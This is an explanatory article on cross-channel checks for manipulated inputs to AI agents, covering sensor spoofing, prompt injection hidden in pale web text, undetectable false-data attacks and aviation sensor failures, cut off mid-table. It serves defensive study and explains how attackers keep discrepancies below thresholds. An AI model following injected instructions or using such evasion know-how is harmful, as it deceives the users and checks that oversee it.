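# Cross-checking one sensory channel against another to detect manipulated inputs to AI agents

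## What a cross-channel check is

A cross-channel check compares two sources of information about the same thing and treats a mismatch as a sign that someone may have tampered with one of them. For example, a self-driving car may have a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Suppose the LiDAR returns a dense clump of points, roughly the size of a car, eight metres ahead, but the camera shows empty road there. If the software relies on the LiDAR alone, it will brake hard for nothing, and the driver behind may not stop in time. Comparing the two sensors lets the software flag the obstacle as suspect before it acts.

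Researchers have produced phantoms of this kind. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors near the road deflected laser pulses, and the object detector of Autoware, an open-source driving system, classified the resulting points as an obstacle. But such phantoms can be hard to produce. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that blindly replaying recorded fake signals never produced an obstacle in the perception software of Baidu's Apollo. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues still rate fake objects closer than five metres as difficult to create against modern hardware.

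A *channel* is one route by which information about the world reaches an agent, such as a camera, a microphone, or the text of a web page. A *manipulated input* is input that someone has altered or fabricated so that the agent believes or does something wrong. *Spoofing* is manipulation that feeds a sensor a false signal, which the sensor accepts as real. Agents that read web pages and email face *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in the material and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The instructions may be in text too pale or too small for a person to notice. These agents also have a second channel, since they can take a screenshot and pass it to a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text.

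A *single-channel attack* alters one channel and leaves the others intact, while a *coordinated attack* alters two or more so that their false signals match. An *adaptive attacker* knows how the check works and designs the manipulation to pass it. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result.

### The parts of a check

Every check starts from two observations of the same thing. A camera produces a flat grid of pixels and a LiDAR produces points in space, so a check has to bring them into a common view before comparing them. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a published defence called LIFE, which matches objects found in the camera image against those found in the LiDAR data, compares raw image features with raw laser depths, and compares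 each sensor's output with a prediction of that output.

A cross-channel check also depends on how closely the designer expects the channels to agree when both report the same reality. Physics sometimes allows a very strict standard. An article in GPS World describes a receiver that uses motion sensors to predict the phase of the satellite signal at its antenna; under open sky, with authentic signals, the prediction matches the measurement to within millimetres. Speech transcripts need a looser standard because two recognisers may write different words for the same sounds. In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) therefore convert each transcript into a code for its pronunciation before comparing them. A check will raise false alarms if the designer expects too much agreement and miss manipulated inputs if the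 designer expects too little.

The *discrepancy score* is a number that says how far two channels are from the agreement expected of them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, propose one for depth, though they have not tested it:

discrepancy = |camera depth − radar depth| ÷ (camera uncertainty + radar uncertainty)

Their version adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that it can never be zero. Suppose the camera puts the vehicle ahead at 60 metres, give or take 5, and the radar puts it at 20, give or take 1. The score is the 40-metre gap divided by the combined uncertainty of 6 metres, or about 6.7. If fog widens the camera's uncertainty to 20 metres, the same gap scores only 1.9. Dividing by the uncertainty keeps an imprecise channel from raising much of an alarm on its own.

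The *threshold* is the score above which the check raises an alarm. With a threshold of 3, the first case above raises an alarm and the foggy one does not. The *detection rate* is the share of manipulated inputs that raise an alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of untampered inputs that do. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more manipulated inputs. Zeng and colleagues set their threshold so that fewer than 5% of clean recordings would raise an alarm, and the check caught at least 99.83% of 2,400 manipulated ones. Researchers use the *AUROC* to judge a score without choosing a threshold. It measures how well the score separates manipulated from untampered inputs over all thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

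Last, the agent has to respond to the alarm, for example by ignoring the disputed object, slowing down or asking a person. This step gets less attention than the score, and a poor choice of response can give the attacker a new way to cause harm. CARLO, a defence that works on LiDAR data alone, discards an object if many laser pulses appear to pass through it. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds fake points behind a real vehicle, which makes CARLO discard the vehicle. At 50 metres, this worked more than 40% of the time.

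### Fusion and checking

A system with several sensors does not always compare them, though people often assume it does. Usually it performs *fusion*, which combines several channels into one estimate, with or without testing whether they agree. With the two depths above, 60 metres and 20, a fusion rule that weights them equally puts the vehicle at 40 metres, a depth neither sensor reported. The false reading has shifted the estimate, and the planning software receives a single number with no sign of the conflict. A check on the same two readings can detect the disagreement and withhold the estimate.

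Real fusion systems do more than average their inputs, and some of them filter out manipulated data as a side effect. Hallyburton and colleagues tested several fusion algorithms against the attack from the opening example, in which fake LiDAR obstacles are placed without regard to the camera image. For three of the algorithms, the attack success rate was generally below 5%, even without a specialised defence. A fourth, EPNET, remained vulnerable. They attributed this to its poor baseline performance, since nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

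That protection can cover one channel and not the other. Zhou and colleagues tested five models that fuse camera and radar, corrupting one sensor at a time in recorded drives. Radar errors did little harm to object detection. In a model named CRN, mean average precision, the usual accuracy measure for detectors, fell from 0.575 to 0.530 under the most severe radar depth errors. But even moderate damage to the camera image caused severe losses. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models rely on the camera and often discard radar measurements that conflict with it. This amounts to a check that favors the camera, so it doesn't help when the camera is the channel under attack.

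Much of the attack literature also leaves open how well sensor fusion resists attacks. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which researchers had tested only 4 against a system with sensor fusion. Anyone assessing a product should therefore ask where it compares the channels and what it does when they disagree, not just whether it has both a camera and a LiDAR.

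A car that uses a cross-channel check still needs fusion, because the check only raises an alarm and doesn't provide the distance to the next vehicle. The alarm also doesn't identify the corrupted sensor, since Zhou and colleagues point out that a corrupted camera and a corrupted radar can produce the same disagreement. They suggest comparing each sensor's readings with a prediction from the preceding moments to find the sensor that has deviated, then reducing its weight in the fusion, though so far this is only a design.

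### Separate sensors and separate readings

The second channel can be a different sensor, as with camera and LiDAR, or a different reading of the same signal. Zeng and colleagues built a check of the second kind, which compares how several speech recognisers transcribe the same recording. They took recordings to which an attacker had added noise too faint for a listener to notice, tuned to make one recogniser produce a chosen sentence. One such recording sounds to a person like "I wish you wouldn't", but the recogniser under attack, an early version of Mozilla's DeepSpeech, transcribed it as "A sight for sore eyes". Services from Google and Amazon transcribed it correctly, and the next version of DeepSpeech transcribed it as "I wish you live". The other recognisers did not produce the attacker's sentence because the noise was tuned to peculiarities of the first model that they did not share.

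Having a second interpreter read the same signal can reveal manipulation aimed at the first, but not a false signal that every interpreter reads correctly. If someone plays a convincing imitation of the owner's voice saying "unlock the door", speech recognisers will all agree on the words. To detect the imitation, the agent needs a sensor that picks up something else about the event, such as whether anyone in the room was moving their lips.

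A second sensor can reveal a false signal injected into the first. For example, laser pulses that create a phantom car in LiDAR data do not add a car to the camera image. The check helps only where both sensors measure some property in common, so LiDAR data that shows only the shape of a road sign cannot reveal that a camera has misread the lettering. The check also does not expose a physical decoy. If an attacker places a cardboard car in the road, both sensors will correctly detect a car-shaped object.

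The text of a web page and its screenshot are closer to two readings of one source than to two sensors, since both derive from a file that one author wrote. Comparing them can expose text that is in the file but not visible on the screen, but it cannot detect a lie that the page shows openly. Other checks of this kind compare two aspects of one signal rather than the outputs of two interpreters. *That Person Moves Like a Car* presents PercepGuard, which compares the label that a vision system gives an object with the way the object moves. With added context, such as the speed of the car carrying the camera, it detected 99% of attacks by adaptive attackers, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

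Nagao and Machida (2026) studied both kinds of redundancy in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They combined detectors in a driving simulator, either by running different models or by using images from several cameras. They studied ordinary errors rather than attacks, but their result that no voting rule can recover from an error shared by all the versions also applies to cross-channel checks. A check can't detect a shared error because the error produces no disagreement to measure.

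### The assumption about the attacker

A cross-channel check assumes that the attacker does not control both channels. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for a system that compares radio messages from other vehicles with what a car's own sensors detect. The assumption holds when an attacker fakes satellite positioning signals and leaves the LiDAR and radar alone, but not when the attacker also manipulates the onboard sensors. Coordinated attacks have succeeded in simulation. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) inserted matching phantoms into camera and LiDAR data from 400 recorded scenes and deceived the perception model 85.5% of the time.

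An attacker doesn't have to break into each channel separately. Two channels can go wrong together through a *common dependency*, which is something they share, such as a clock, a calibration or an author. Independence also tends to fail in less obvious ways.

An attacker who controls only one channel can still succeed if the other channel cannot contradict the false input. For example, a single camera image does not determine how far away an object is. Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this by placing fake LiDAR points in line with a real vehicle but at the wrong distance, so that the points still matched the image. All eight perception systems they tested were vulnerable, including five that fused camera and LiDAR. Most of this work was simulation on recorded drives, but a physical experiment showed that a laser could put the points there. A cross-channel check therefore has to assume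 both that the attacker controls only one channel and that the untouched channel carries information that would be different if the claim were false.

Channels also often disagree when there is no attacker. A lens gets dusty, a sensor fails, or fog or heavy snow degrades the LiDAR. If two sensors take their readings 50 milliseconds apart, they will place a car approaching at 20 metres per second one metre apart, even though both are correct. An alarm is evidence that something is wrong with the comparison, and in a system that attackers rarely target, most alarms may well have ordinary causes.

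### Where the idea comes from

Engineers compared duplicate components long before they worried about adversaries. Jervan's lecture slides, *Redundancy (Hardware and software)*, give the example of the EDVAC computer of 1949, which had two arithmetic units and compared their results. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, by Levitt, Melliar-Smith and Shostak, describes a machine that runs each repeated task on several processors and votes on the outcome, so that with three copies it survives any single failure. Duplicate sensors can be compared in the same way, and this now has a security use. Sound at the right pitch can disturb the motion sensors that keep a drone stable, and Zhang and colleagues note that flight controllers such as Pixhawk carry several of these sensors with different resonant frequencies.

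Duplicate hardware does not help if every copy runs the same faulty program. Multiversion programming, also known as N-version programming, addresses this by having separate teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run in parallel and a vote decides the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) credits the 1977 proposal to Chen and Avizienis, who conceived it as a software counterpart to redundant hardware. They expected it to work because the versions would fail independently, but later experiments did not support that assumption. Zeng and colleagues based their speech check directly on this method, using commercial recognisers in place of programs written by separate teams.

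A third precursor came from the web, where the check was aimed at adversaries from the start. Some sites practise cloaking, which means sending one version of a page to a search engine's crawler and another to human visitors, so that the page ranks for content visitors never see. The obvious test is to download the page as a crawler and as a visitor, then compare the copies. *Cloaking and Redirection* (2005) applied this test to two collections of pages and estimated that 3% of one and 9% of the other used some kind of cloaking. In a sample from the second collection that was checked by hand, however, only about a third of the cloaked pages appeared intended to manipulate rankings. Wu and Davison's *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006) therefore used two steps, with a filter to pick out candidate pages and a trained classifier to decide which differences were deceptive.

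## Choosing the channels to compare, and how many

The builder chooses the channels before considering scores or thresholds. The first step is to list every route by which the agent learns about the world, including routes that don't look like sensors, such as a stored map. For each route, the builder notes who can alter what arrives through it and what access they would need, such as an account on a website, a loudspeaker in the room, or a laser at the roadside. The builder then looks for common dependencies through which one act could corrupt two channels. Finally, the builder checks that both channels carry information about the fact on which the agent will act, since two independent channels don't help if they cover different things.

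For three kinds of agent, with one plausible pair of channels each, the result might look like this:

| Agent | Channels | Who can alter them, and with what access | Common dependency | Fact that both report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent | Page text; screenshot | The page's author alters both by editing one file. A visitor who can post a comment alters part of both. | The file, its author, the browser | Which words the page displays |
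| Voice assistant | Microphone; camera facing the speaker | Anyone who can play sound in the room reaches the microphone. The camera takes something placed in its view. | The device's clock and processor; a television reaches both | Whether someone in view is speaking, and when |
| Car | Camera; LiDAR | Someone at the roadside can put a printed pattern in the camera's view. The LiDAR takes laser pulses or mirrors aimed at it. | Clock, calibration, onboard network | Where objects are, and their rough shape |

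The web agent has the weakest pair of channels, because anyone who can write to one can usually write to the other. To check whether a bank account number on the page is genuine, the agent needs a channel with a different author, such as the company's own payment records.

The access column has to cover the whole path from the world to the comparison. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) models an attack on a sensor and an attack on the link that carries its readings in the same way, since the receiver gets a false number in both cases. An attacker who can write to a network shared by a camera and a LiDAR can falsify the data from both, even if the two sensors rely on different physics.

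The last column depends on the fact being checked as well as on the pair of channels. In the vehicles that Zhang and colleagues describe, cameras, LiDAR and radar mostly serve perception, while satellite receivers and motion sensors serve localisation. A satellite receiver therefore can't confirm an obstacle that the LiDAR detects. But some cars also locate themselves by matching camera images against a detailed map, and in those cars the camera and the receiver can check each other on position. The camera may still be the only channel that can read a road sign. It makes sense to fill in the table once for each fact that matters, and to mark the facts that only one channel covers.

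### Why independence has to be shown

People usually argue that two channels fail independently by pointing to differences between them, such as different manufacturers or development teams. The benefit of a second channel depends heavily on that independence. Suppose each channel is wrong on 1% of scenes. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong on one scene in 10,000. If half of the scenes that mislead the first channel also mislead the second, both will be wrong on one scene in 200, which is fifty times as often.

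The best-known test of such an argument is a 1986 experiment on N-version programming, which means running several separately written programs and taking a vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program from one specification and told them not to discuss it. The program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

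Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases in which two or more failed together. There were actually 1,255, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Each common fault in the first analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

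About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, tuning each channel separately until it performs well could also leave the errors that channels share, which would be a problem for a cross-channel check.

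Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the experiment covered only one application and that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming may fall below what independence predicts, not that the method fails. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. This gives the question practical interest again, though extra versions add little reliability if they share the same faults.

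It is safer to apply Knight and Leveson's method to sensors than their numbers. Some earlier experiments had accepted an output as correct whenever two program versions agreed, so they could not detect errors that both versions shared. Knight and Leveson could count these errors because they had a trusted reference. A builder with labelled recordings can do the same. If the camera is wrong in 2% of scenes and the LiDAR in 1%, a builder who assumes these errors are independent would expect both to be wrong in about 20 scenes out of 100,000. If the count is 200, the two channels fail together ten times as often as expected.

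Such a test can refute independence more easily than establish it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. Random test cases can also understate the risk from an attacker, who chooses the inputs. Two cases in a million hardly matter when radar echoes arrive by chance, but an attacker who can find and reproduce one of them can make eight programs fail at will. Good results on ordinary recordings therefore do not replace the access table.

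### Sensors that froze together

Identical sensors are an obvious way to get a second channel, and aviation has long relied on them. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the sea off southern France during a check flight, killing all seven people aboard. The aircraft had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Its computers used this angle to prevent a stall, in which the wing loses lift because the angle is too steep.

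Sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed put until the end of the flight, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. Both failed because of the same wash three days earlier. Workers had rinsed dust from the fuselage without properly protecting the sensors, and water got inside and froze during the flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigators' final report.

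*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the findings of that report. The two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees (the Flight Safety Foundation gives 3.7 for the second). These values were close together and normal for cruising flight, and the monitoring system did not warn the crew. The crew later slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet, expecting the stall protection to activate, but it could not because it was using the frozen values. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning 62 seconds before the recordings ended. The crew also contributed to the accident by improvising the test at a low altitude and not correcting the nose-up trim during the recovery.

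Another comparison on the aircraft did catch the problem. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel consumed. When the two results disagreed, a display showed "CHECK GW", for gross weight, but the crew did not notice it. Fuel consumption does not depend on the angle-of-attack sensors, so this estimate remained reliable when two of the three sensors failed. A rough estimate from an unrelated source was more useful for detecting this fault than a second copy of the same instrument.

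A later incident shows what can happen when a computer rejects the sensor that disagrees with the majority. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people aboard when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same value. According to BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigators, the flight control computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that deviated too far. Until they rejected one, they used only sensors 1 and 2, the frozen pair, in their further calculations. The computers calculated that the wing was close to stalling and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the pilots disengaged the autopilot, the computers rejected sensor 3, which was still moving.

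The crew regained level flight by pulling back on the stick, but they had to keep pulling. Technicians on the ground looked at the three values and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. The pilots then switched off the unit that handled sensor 2, which disabled the faulty protection, and landed safely. Investigators examined all three sensors at the manufacturer and found no contamination or damage that would explain the freezing, so a builder can't count on finding every dependency the channels share in advance.

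The FAA, the American aviation regulator, later required new software for this family of aircraft that better detects several blocked sensors at once. The FAA (2019) ordered further upgrades after reports of multiple blockages. These blockages were accidental, but an attacker who could make the same two sensors agree would have benefited from the averaging rule in the same way.

### How many channels

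Suppose that every sensor measures the whole state (everything the agent needs to know) without noise, and that an attacker can corrupt any *s* of the sensors. The agent needs at least *s* + 1 sensors to detect the attack, so that at least one correct reading remains to conflict with the false ones. It needs at least 2*s* + 1 to identify the corrupted sensors, so that correct readings always outnumber false ones. If one sensor is corrupted, for example, the agent needs two sensors to detect the attack and three to identify the corrupted one.

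Having 2*s* sensors is not enough to identify *s* bad ones, because the readings can split evenly. If two distance sensors report 20 metres and two report 35, no algorithm can tell from the readings alone which pair was attacked. In the two Airbus cases, two of three sensors were wrong. Three sensors are enough to detect that something is wrong once the correct one's reading diverges from the others, but identifying the two bad sensors would have taken five.

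Real sensors rarely measure a system's whole state, so the number of sensors can overstate the protection they give. *Linear system security* (2017) instead uses the security index, the smallest number of sensors an attacker must corrupt to make an undetectable attack possible. An attack on *s* sensors is always detectable if *s* is below the index, and always correctable if *s* is below half of it. In the paper's example, a system has seven sensors and a security index of five, so an attacker must corrupt at least five sensors to avoid detection and at least three to prevent correction. When each sensor measures the whole state, the index equals the number of sensors, and the simple rule applies.

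The index can be lower than the number of sensors because the attacker can falsify whichever fact the fewest sensors measure. If only five of seven sensors can tell a near obstacle from a distant one, an attacker who corrupts those five can make a near obstacle seem distant, or the reverse, without being detected.

The rule also assumes that the agent doesn't know which sensors the attacker reached. With better knowledge, it needs fewer channels. If a builder can show that the attacker can't reach one channel, two channels are enough for both purposes, because the protected channel is right in any disagreement. Protecting one channel can be a better use of money than adding exposed sensors, but the design then depends entirely on nobody being able to reach the protected one.

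### Attacks that leave no trace

The counting rule has a compact mathematical form, which also describes exactly what an undetectable attack looks like. For sensors whose readings depend linearly on the state, and leaving out ordinary measurement error, the model is

y = Hx + a

Here *x* is the list of unknown quantities, such as distances, and *y* is the list of sensor readings. The matrix *H* contains what each sensor should read for a given state, and *a* is what the attacker adds to each reading, with a zero for every sensor left alone. The agent knows *y* and *H* and calculates an estimate of the state, written x̂, that fits the readings as closely as possible. It then compares the actual readings with those that the estimate predicts:

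residual = y − Hx̂

The size of the residual serves as a discrepancy score for any number of sensors at once.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this test has a blind spot. If the attack has the form a = Hc, for any list of errors *c*, the residual is the same as it would have been without the attack, while the estimate shifts by exactly *c*. The reason takes one line:

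y = Hx + Hc = H(x + c)

The manipulated readings are the same as those uncompromised sensors would give if the state were x + c. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the predicted and received readings both shift by Hc, so the difference between them stays the same. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the attack adds nothing to the score.

For example, two sensors both measure the distance to a car 20 metres away, so *H* is a column of two ones, and with equal weights the best estimate is the average of the readings. If the attacker adds 15 metres to the first reading, the readings are 35 and 20, the estimate is 27.5, and the residuals are plus 7.5 and minus 7.5 metres. The check detects the conflict, but the residuals are the same size, so they don't show which sensor is corrupted. If the attacker adds 15 metres to both readings, the estimate is 35 and both residuals are zero, so the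 check doesn't detect the 15-metre error.

In the first case, adding a third sensor makes it possible to identify the corrupted one. Readings of 35, 20 and 20 average 25, leaving residuals of plus 10, minus 5 and minus 5, so the corrupted sensor has the largest residual. If the attacker alters two of the three sensors, the readings become 35, 35 and 20. The average is then 30, and the residuals are plus 5, plus 5 and minus 10. An agent that discards the sensor with the largest residual will now discard the only accurate one. Power engineers knew this problem as "interacting bad measurements" before Liu and colleagues, and it is essentially what happened to the third sensor on the A321.

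The same algebra covers an attack on one sensor that the other cannot contradict. Suppose the state consists of an object's direction and distance. The camera measures only direction, while the LiDAR measures both. An attacker who changes only the distance in the LiDAR data satisfies a = Hc, because a real change in distance would not alter the camera's reading either. The published attacks that place false LiDAR points in line with a real vehicle work in a similar way. For distance, this pair has a security index of one.

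Liu and colleagues tested their result in simulation on standard models of power networks. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually give one chosen quantity a specific false value by controlling only 10 meters. The large number of meters gave little protection because the attacker only had to falsify readings from the few that responded to that quantity. Liu and colleagues also proved that, with *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find some undetectable attack. For the two distance sensors, m − n = 1, so an attacker who controls both can deceive the agent undetected, as in the example.

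The attack is hard to carry out. The attacker has to know *H*, which for a power grid means the current layout of the network. This layout changes often, and normally only the control centre has it. The attacker also has to alter the readings of physically protected meters or intercept them on the way. The linear model is an approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators might notice anomalies that the residual test does not detect.

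An attacker against a car's perception would face a different problem, since no simple matrix connects a street scene to the pixels of a camera image, but the same principle applies. If the false signals in every channel match what some other possible state of the world would have produced, comparing the channels can't expose them. Researchers have demonstrated coordinated attacks on camera and LiDAR that approximate this. Real sensors also have noise, so the threshold can't be zero, and an attacker can hide a further error below it even without matching the channels perfectly.

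### When no single sensor sees everything

A sensor that measures only part of the state can reveal more over time. One reading of a car's position says nothing about its speed, but two readings a second apart do. Engineers call a system *observable* if its readings over some period are enough to work out its full state. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi used this idea to extend the counting rule to systems that change over time, with the model

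x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t)

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and *C* plays the role that *H* played before. Their result is that the agent can recover the true state despite *s* corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2*s* sensors. Detection alone requires less redundancy. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) states that a system that stays observable after losing any 2*s* sensors can detect attacks on up to 2*s* of them and correct attacks on up to *s*.

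The proof uses the same even split as before. Suppose only 2*s* sensors would react differently to two possible states. The attacker makes half of them report the false state, while the other half report the true one. If the other state were true, an attacker could produce identical data by corrupting the other half, so no method can identify the true state in both cases.

An agent that uses three position sensors and two speed sensors to track a vehicle moving at constant speed can correct one corrupted sensor, but not two. To correct one, it must still be able to determine position and speed after losing any two sensors. It can, because at least one position sensor remains, and its readings over time give both. To correct two, it would have to do the same after losing any four, but a speed sensor alone can't show where the vehicle started. Five sensors that each measured both position and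 speed would tolerate two corrupted ones. The speed sensors still help check speed, but they don't provide independent measurements of position.

This example is an exception to a more encouraging theorem. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for almost all choices of *A* and *C*, the number of correctable sensors is the largest whole number below half the total, just as it is when each sensor measures everything. "Almost all" here means roughly that a system with randomly chosen numbers would satisfy the theorem with certainty. Engineered systems are not random, though. For example, a speed sensor has an exact zero in its row of *C* where position would be, and such zeros can make the system an exception.

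A builder therefore has to calculate the number for the actual system. The straightforward method checks every subset of sensors, up to 32 for five sensors and about a billion for thirty. This is easy for the handful of sensors on a typical robot, but Fawzi and colleagues consider a much faster general method very unlikely. Observing for longer can raise the number only until there are as many time steps as quantities in the state.

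Even when the state can be recovered in principle, computing it can be difficult. The ideal method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain all the readings, which becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster approximation that minimises the total size of the unexplained errors, but it may correct fewer corrupted sensors than the ideal method.

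These theorems place no limit on the size of the false readings, which makes them stronger than methods designed for ordinary faults. But they assume that the agent knows *A* and *C* exactly and that both are linear. The basic result also assumes no measurement noise, though *On Redundant Observability* proposes an estimator for noise of limited size. For a class of nonlinear systems, *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) gives a condition that also requires more than twice as many sensors as corrupted ones. None of these results directly covers a neural network that turns an image into a list of objects, because nobody can write down an exact *C* for it, so for such an agent the theorems are best read as an optimistic limit.

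Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same during the estimate. They argue that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. That seems reasonable for an attacker who breaks into meters one by one, but less so for one who can point a laser at one sensor and then at another.

The value of *s* is the assumption most likely to fail. The theorems assume a value for *s*, and the builder has to work it out from the access table by asking how many sensors one attacker or accident could corrupt together. Adding identical sensors increases the total, but it may increase *s* just as fast. With five identical angle-of-attack sensors, the A320 would have met the requirement for identifying two bad ones, but the same careless rinse could have let water into all five.

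## Measuring disagreement and setting the alarm

Once the builder has chosen the channels, the check needs a discrepancy score and a threshold. Both depend on how much the channels disagree without tampering, because an attacker can avoid detection by keeping the disagreement within the range the builder has to tolerate.

### Scores for different kinds of channel

For physical quantities such as distance or speed, the usual score divides the gap between the two readings by their expected noise, as in the depth score that Zhou and colleagues propose. Engineers measure noise by its standard deviation, roughly the typical size of a random error. If errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of untampered comparisons score below 1 and 99.7% below 3. That depth score adds the two uncertainties, which is slightly lenient because independent errors partly cancel. The combined standard deviation of independent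 errors is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations.

Sensors often report several quantities at once, such as how far ahead an object is and how far to the side. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, combine the differences into one score:

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Here *r* is the list of differences, and the matrix Σ describes how large they normally are and how they vary together. For one quantity, *z* is the earlier score squared. Without an attack, *z* follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of quantities, so the builder can look up the threshold for any false alarm rate. For two quantities and a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 13.8. Murguia and Ruths compare readings with a mathematical prediction instead of a second sensor, but the arithmetic is the same.

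Some comparisons rest on a physical limit. In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that collect data from ground sensors, with a language model deciding which sensors to visit. Each sensor reports its backlog of data packets, and the drones keep their own record of what they collect. If a drone collects 24 packets, the backlog can't fall by more than 24. If a sensor always reported triple its true backlog, the reported number would fall by at least 60, even if as many new packets as possible arrived in the meantime, so the check would reject the report.

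Comparing transcripts requires a measure of similarity, such as the share of words that differ or how close the words sound. "Turn of the kitchen light" and "turn on the kitchen light" each differ from "turn off the kitchen light" in one word out of five, so the first measure scores them equally, even though one is a harmless misspelling and the other reverses the command. Comparing sounds helps with the misspelling, but "on" and "off" still sound fairly alike. Both measures are therefore better at detecting attacks that replace a whole sentence than attacks that change one word.

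A photograph and a caption share neither units nor words. To compare them, a neural network can turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, with training that places matching images and texts close together. A common score for two embeddings *u* and *v* is

distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. It has no physical unit, so the builder can't look up its normal range in a sensor's data sheet and has to learn it from examples. The distance works best for detecting gross mismatches, such as a picture of a dog beside text about an invoice, and one wrong digit in the invoice may hardly change it.

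When two streams record the same events, such as audio of a voice and video of the speaker's lips, a check can shift one stream in time until it best matches the other. The score is the difference between that offset and the usual one, which may not be zero because a wireless microphone, for example, may always lag by the same fraction of a second. Other scores also need the streams aligned, or they will measure the delay along with the disagreement. The documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, describes a delay setting for each sensor and a buffer that holds readings until the software can use them at the correct time.

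### How noise gives the attacker room

Suppose a camera puts a car 42 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a LiDAR puts it at 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The calculation is

combined noise = √(2² + 0.1²) ≈ 2.0 metres

score = |42 − 40| ÷ 2.0 ≈ 1

A difference of one standard deviation is ordinary. With a threshold of 3, the check accepts differences of up to 6 metres, so a false shift of about that size in the LiDAR reading can pass, though the exact limit depends on the camera's error at that moment. In this scene the camera overestimates the distance by 2 metres, and any LiDAR reading between 36 and 48 metres would pass. Averaged over many scenes, the check flags about 16% of comparisons after a 4-metre shift and about half after a 6-metre shift.

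The less precise sensor determines how far an attacker can shift a reading undetected, even when the attack is on the more precise one. Cutting the LiDAR's error from ten centimetres to one leaves the tolerance at 6 metres, while halving the camera's error reduces it to 3. In the simulation by Homaei and colleagues, doubling the noise in measurements of radio signal loss raised the smallest distortion that was always detected from 2.4% to 5.0%.

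The score also depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. Zhou and colleagues warn that a sensor under attack can still report high confidence in a wrong reading. An attack that blurs the camera image can also lower the score, as fog does, if the software responds by reporting more uncertainty.

### How many alarms are real

A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if manipulated inputs are rare. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, reports a rate of 0.092% for a tool that compares a document's text with its rendered image. Suppose that such a tool also catches every attack. Out of a million documents, it would produce these alarms:

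| Share of documents manipulated | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 911 | 92% |
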